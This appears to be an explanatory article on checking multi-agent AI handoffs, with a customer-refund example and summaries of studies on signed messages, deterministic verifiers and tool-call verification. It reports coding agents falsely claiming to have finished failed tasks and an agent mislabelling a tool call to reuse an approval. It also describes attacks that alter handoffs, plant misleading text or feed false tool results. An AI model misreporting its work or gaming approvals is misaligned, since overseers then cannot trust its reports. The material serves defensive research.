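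Programmers at MIT assumed that their files were safe in transit because the network verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, the computers that passed data between local networks. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and a faulty one swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes it passed. It damaged the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings. An orchestrator can do the same kind of damage if it changes a limit in an instruction before passing it on, even when every message arrives intact.

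The argument applies to receipts too. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned a receipt for every message it delivered, but the receipts were of little use to applications because they didn't show whether the other computer had acted on the message. Only the application on that computer could confirm that.

Early checks are still worth making because they save time. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file that takes 100 messages arrives complete only 37% of the time, and resending the whole file after each failure would be slow. In the refund example, rejecting a malformed amount immediately keeps the agents from doing work that would fail the final check.

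Designers also have to decide where the ends are. Saltzer and colleagues point out that when two people talk on a poor line, they are the ends, and either can ask the other to repeat something. Someone playing back a recorded message can't do that. A handoff is more like the recording, because the payments agent usually can't ask Alice anything. The two ends are therefore her request and the payment, and a check between the orchestrator and the payments agent covers only part of the path between them.

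A refund is harder to check than a copied file, though. Software can check whether the copy is identical to the original, but a payment has no original to match, so a person or a model has to write a rule that separates the payments that satisfy Alice's request from those that don't.

### Receipts and signatures

Ghumare explains that under A2A 1.0, an agent that sends notifications about a task must try to deliver each one at least once, and may deliver the same one twice. Software that pays a customer whenever an "approved" notification arrives could therefore pay twice.

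A2A also lets an agent's owner sign its agent card, the file that gives its name, skills and address. This guards against a forged card that copies a trusted one and changes only the address. But the signature shows only that the card hasn't been changed since it was signed, so the company still has to decide whether it trusts the owner of the key.

Encryption protects a message between two computers, but agents often communicate through an outside gateway that decrypts each message before passing it on. The gateway could change the message. Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, defend against this by sending the same message over several routes:

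1. The sender calculates a digest, a short number that changes if anyone alters the message.
2. Three routes carry the message and its digest. Two more carry only the digest.
3. The receiver accepts the message if at least three of the five routes report the same digest.

A dishonest gateway can replace the digest along with the message, so only the vote provides protection. Every attack failed when one or two routes were compromised and succeeded once there were three or more. Lun and colleagues acknowledge that both results follow from the design.

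In one deployment, a checker model that judged the messages used 35 times as many tokens as *MIRROR*. In other tests, it blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs in one agent framework but none in another.

It is harder to find routes that fail independently. Five routes split two, two and one among three providers can survive the loss of any one provider, but five routes through a single provider give no protection against that provider. The experiments ran every route over the same system, so they tested the vote but not whether routes fail independently. A digital signature gives a stronger guarantee than voting and needs only one route, if the company can issue and protect the keys. Neither method helps if the orchestrator itself wrongly writes $2,000, because all five routes will then agree on that amount.

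### What a strict format can catch

A message format can prevent some ambiguity. In Ghosh's proof-carrying messages (PCM), each field has a declared type. Amounts of money are written as whole numbers of the currency's smallest unit, so a dollar amount of 20000 can only mean $200.

The rules are strict because two programs can read the same text differently. In an early test, two programs checked the same messages and got different results for five of them. All five contained numbers such as 1e400, which one program read as infinity and the other rejected. Ghosh then banned such numbers.

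A well-formed message can still lead to the wrong decision. Chen and colleagues found that even when nobody was attacking the system, agents built on a small model, Qwen3-8B, broke a requirement in 62.5% of tasks with free-text handoffs and 56.2% with structured ones.

### Making the sender prove what it says

A handoff can also contain claims about the past, such as "Alice approved refunds up to $200". With PCM, the payments agent does not have to take the orchestrator's word for this:

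1. Alice approves a grant, which allows refunds on order 81 up to $200 for one hour.
2. A separate service, the signer, records her approval in a log. Agents cannot write to the log or use the signer's keys.
3. The orchestrator asks for a $120 refund and attaches the grant and the records of the approval. The signer signs the whole message.
4. Software on the payments agent's side checks the signatures, confirms that the records belong to the log and compares $120 with the limit.

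The software marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim counts as proven only if someone other than the sending agent produced the record that supports it. If the orchestrator adds that "the refund tests passed" and attaches nothing, the software accepts the message but marks that claim as unproven. If the orchestrator asks for $500, the software rejects the message because the grant's limit is $200.

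Linking an approval to the right action was difficult. Agents name their own tool calls, so an agent could ask Alice to approve reading a file, name that call "refund-81-approved" and later cite her approval for a refund. PCM therefore requires linked records of the proposed call, the question put to Alice and her answer. An earlier version also let an agent use a $5 approval for a $50 request. Ghosh found this during testing and added a check that the approval covers the request.

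The evaluation used 926 messages from runs in which software actually executed tests, fetched pages and recorded approvals. Of the messages, 712 contained or relied on something false. Ghosh compared PCM with models of what a receiver can check under other standards.

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond plain A2A | 712 |
| Signed web requests, with a check for repeats | 682 |
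| Receipts from a tamper-evident log | 550 |
| AP2 mandates | 504 |
| The last three together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

The 10 messages that PCM accepted all cited evidence that was out of date. For example, a test had passed, but someone then changed the code and the test failed. Approvals can go out of date in the same way if Alice changes her mind. A receiver can refuse old evidence, but it has to check the current state to know whether the evidence still holds.

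PCM rejected 626 of the other false messages and marked 76 as unproven, so a receiver that acts on unproven claims loses part of the protection. It also rejected 2 of 83 honest messages because a website returned "not found" and PCM treated this as a failure to reach the site. Ghosh aimed to accept no false messages and to prove at least 99% of honest claims. PCM missed both targets, proving 97.4% of honest claims.

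The comparison somewhat favours PCM. Ghosh chose the kinds of lies and modelled the other standards from their specifications without running their software. AP2 was never meant to prove that a test passed. Still, 365 false messages got past three kinds of signature at once, which suggests that signatures need to be combined with a rule connecting each claim to a record.

PCM takes only about a millisecond to check a message. Its main drawback is that it requires trust in the signer, because anyone who controls the signer can forge approvals. Proving that a refund was approved also doesn't show that it is correct, so an agent with a valid grant can still refund $200 when the customer is owed $120.

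### Testing the decision against a signed list

To catch a wrong decision, software needs the user's requirements in a form it can test. Chen and colleagues built such a system for a team with an orchestrator, two workers and a merger, the agent that combines the workers' proposals into a final decision. For Alice's refund, it would work like this:

1. The orchestrator copies each requirement word for word ("pay no more than $200") and writes a rule for it (amount ≤ 20000, in cents).
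2. Fixed code discards any item whose quotation does not appear in the request or whose rule it cannot read.
3. The code signs the list. No model ever sees the key.
4. The agents receive the list and do their work. If the signature does not match, the system stops.
5. A deterministic verifier, which is fixed code that always gives the same verdict on the same input, tests the final decision against every rule.
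6. If the decision breaks a rule, the merger gets one chance to correct it. After that, the system refuses to act.

The researchers tested this on 48 invented tasks about computer access, finance approvals and new suppliers. Each task had two mandatory requirements, some preferences and a withdrawn rule as a distraction. In three of the test conditions, an attacker altered the handoff in transit, gave a worker a false tool result, or told the merger that a requirement was optional.

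The table shows how often a team of Qwen3-8B agents carried out a decision that broke a requirement.

| | Structured handoff, no check | Structured handoff, checker model | Unsigned list, fixed code | Signed list, fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Handoff altered on its way | 91.7% | 52.1% | 79.2% | 0% |
| False tool result | 64.6% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
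| Merger misled | 52.1% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Average of the three attacks | 69.4% | 29.2% | 35.4% | 9.0% |

The signed list reduced violations under attack from 69.4% to 9.0%, but the signature helped only when someone altered the handoff. An unsigned list gave little protection against that attack because the verifier enforces forged rules as well as real ones. Against the other two attacks, and with no attack, the improvement came from testing the decision.

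However, the signed list did not help the agents make better decisions. With no attack, they completed 43.8% of tasks correctly with or without it. The list mostly turned violations into refusals, which made up 39.6% of the results. When someone had altered the handoff, the system refused to act in nearly every task and completed none. A refusal is better than a violation when a payment can wait, as long as someone deals with the refusal.

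### Fixed code against a checker model

The researchers also had a checker model judge the same decisions as the verifier, using the same information. Of the 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the verifier caught 78.7% and the checker caught 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions, the verifier's false alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points lower than the checker's. The verifier runs in microseconds. Letting a checker model decide used about 1.5 times as many tokens as the unchecked handoff.

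These figures come from one small model and one version of the checker's instructions. A stronger checker might have done better, and the other models made too few bad decisions for a useful comparison.

The verifier applies its rules exactly, and it missed 21% of the violations only because its list of rules was wrong. When the researchers supplied a correct list, violations fell to zero under every attack. With no attack, the rate of correct completions rose from 43.8% to 60.4% because the verifier no longer enforced requirements that did not exist.

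### Better models gained less

Two other models rarely broke requirements when they weren't under attack, so the verifier had few violations to catch. The signed list made both models perform slightly worse.

| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No attack: violations** | | | |
| Structured handoff, no check | 56.2% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Signed list | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
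| **No attack: correct completions** | | | |
| Structured handoff, no check | 43.8% | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| Signed list | 43.8% | 63.9% | 77.8% |
| **Handoff altered on its way: violations** | | | |
| Structured handoff, no check | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Signed list | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Much of gpt-oss-20b's lost work came from the extra step of writing the list. In 8 of its 36 tasks it produced no usable list, in three cases because the software could not read its output format. In other tasks, a model wrote a wrong rule and the verifier enforced it. Violations rose by only three tasks out of 36 for each model, which could be chance. But the increases suggest that a company whose agents already follow instructions well should adopt signed lists to protect against tampering, and should not expect them to reduce ordinary mistakes. The researchers did not test any flagship model.

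### The risk before the signature

A signature protects the list only after the orchestrator has written it. The check on quotations can also miss the orchestrator's mistakes, because a genuine quotation can have the wrong rule attached. If the orchestrator quoted "pay no more than $200" correctly but wrote "amount ≤ 200" in a system that counts cents, the verifier would block every refund over $2. The correct limit is 20,000, and an extra zero would allow refunds of up to $2,000. Qwen3-8B's most common mistake was treating a preference as a requirement, which it did with 54 of 139 items.

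An attacker can exploit the same gap by planting misleading text in what the orchestrator reads before it writes the list. The quotation check does not catch this, because the planted text is part of what the orchestrator received. With signed lists, this attack raised violations from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. All of those violations came from lists that were already wrong when the code signed them.

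Chen and colleagues therefore propose extra checks before signing. For example, the code searches the user's request for words such as "must" and "never" and does not sign if no item on the list covers them. When applied to the recorded runs, these checks blocked every violation the attack had caused.

The checks also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. Of the 34 refused requests, 16 would have ended in a violation and 13 had already failed for another reason. The refusals therefore prevented only five correct completions, although a real company would still have to handle all 34.

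The researchers took some of the words the checks look for from the attacks themselves, so this was close to a best case. An attacker who used different wording might get past the checks. The researchers also suggest showing important rules to the user before signing, as AP2 does with its mandates, but they did not test this.

### Did the money move?

Even a correct payment order can go wrong after the payments agent sends it. Suppose the payment system sends $120, but its reply gets lost. The agent sees an error, tries again and pays the customer twice. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a layer of software around each tool call to prevent this. After an unclear reply, the software looks up what actually happened:

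- If the payment is in the records, it stops.
- If the payment is missing, it tries again with the same reference number, so that the payment system can ignore a duplicate.
- If the records are unclear, it waits and looks again.

The software has to compare the order number and amount, since a record can exist but be incomplete. The shared reference number matters because a recent payment may not be in the records yet. In simulations with customer accounts and invoices, this layer of checks significantly reduced duplicate actions, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. However, someone has to define success for each kind of task.

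An agent's own report that it finished a task is a poor substitute for checking the result. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robots. Claude Code claimed to have finished 82.1% of the tasks it failed, and Codex claimed to have finished 70.9%. A fresh checker model, given only the last images the agent had received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, so the agents often had evidence that they had failed.

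Telling the agents which individual actions had failed only slightly reduced the share of failures that ended in a false claim, from 87.5% to 81.2%. This is expected from the end-to-end argument, because a robot can carry out each movement correctly and still leave the object in the wrong place.

### Correct steps, wrong answer

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) tested how much simple checks help a weak agent. The agent used an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions that required several searches. Fixed code rejected answers that were empty, of the wrong type or copied from a tool's error message. After a rejection, the agent could try again a limited number of times before it had to decline to answer.

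Without the checks, the agent answered none of its ten questions and kept searching until it hit a limit. With them, it answered eight correctly and declined two. Across all the versions the researchers tried, fixed code made eight of the nine successful corrections, and a checker model made one.

This was a small pilot of 47 runs. The ten questions were five questions asked twice, and the second round exactly repeated the first, so the agent solved four questions out of five. The checked version also had other safeguards, including one that stopped the agent from repeating a search. Afoud and Wu accept that this safeguard alone might explain why the agent no longer got stuck.

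One of their failures shows the limit of checking each step separately. The question was about the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the east coast of a continent for England. A version of the agent that planned its searches in advance correctly found the birthplace that identified the continent, but picked the wrong person in the second step and arrived at James Cook in the third. Every step passed because each result was the right kind of answer and appeared in a retrieved text.

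A refund could fail in the same way. The order number and customer could both be real and the amount could be under $200, but the order might belong to a different customer. Software can catch this if it checks that the order belongs to the customer named in the request.

### Where fixed rules stop

Some rules are too vague for software to apply. *No Attack Required* (2026), a study of the instruction packages that give agents new skills, describes one that required "explicit user confirmation in interactive mode" before a destructive action. An agent working alone cannot show a confirmation window, so it may conclude that the rule does not apply. If Alice writes "no more than $200", she might mean each payment or the whole order. Code can hold a refund when a field is empty, but it cannot tell which of these limits she meant.

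Actions that are safe on their own can also break a rule together. In another example from *No Attack Required*, an agent gives an outside collaborator permission to edit a document and then publishes the document. Neither step broke a rule, but the collaborator can now change what the public sees. Likewise, three $150 refunds for order 81 would each be under a $200 limit, so the software would catch the excess only if it kept a running total.

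Other requirements can't be written as a formula. For example, "Refund the customer if the complaint seems reasonable" needs judgement, which a checker model may have to supply. In the tasks that Chen and colleagues used, code could test every requirement exactly because the settings had a few whole-number values.

Companies can add rules as they discover what is missing. Afoud and Wu recommend running a checker model during development and writing a fixed code check for any mistake it keeps finding. Their checker flagged a placeholder answer that had passed every fixed check, and a new check for it took three lines of code.

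That works for mistakes someone has already seen, but people also leave out conditions that they expect anyone sensible to know. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 simple-looking requests with unstated conditions that the models could discover by exploring their surroundings. The best model handled 48.3% of them. The test dates from February 2026 and newer models may do better, but a checker model with the same weakness would not reliably catch what fixed rules miss. For example, Alice's refund could pass all seven checks and still pay the customer twice if the customer's bank had already returned the $120 and no rule covered that case.
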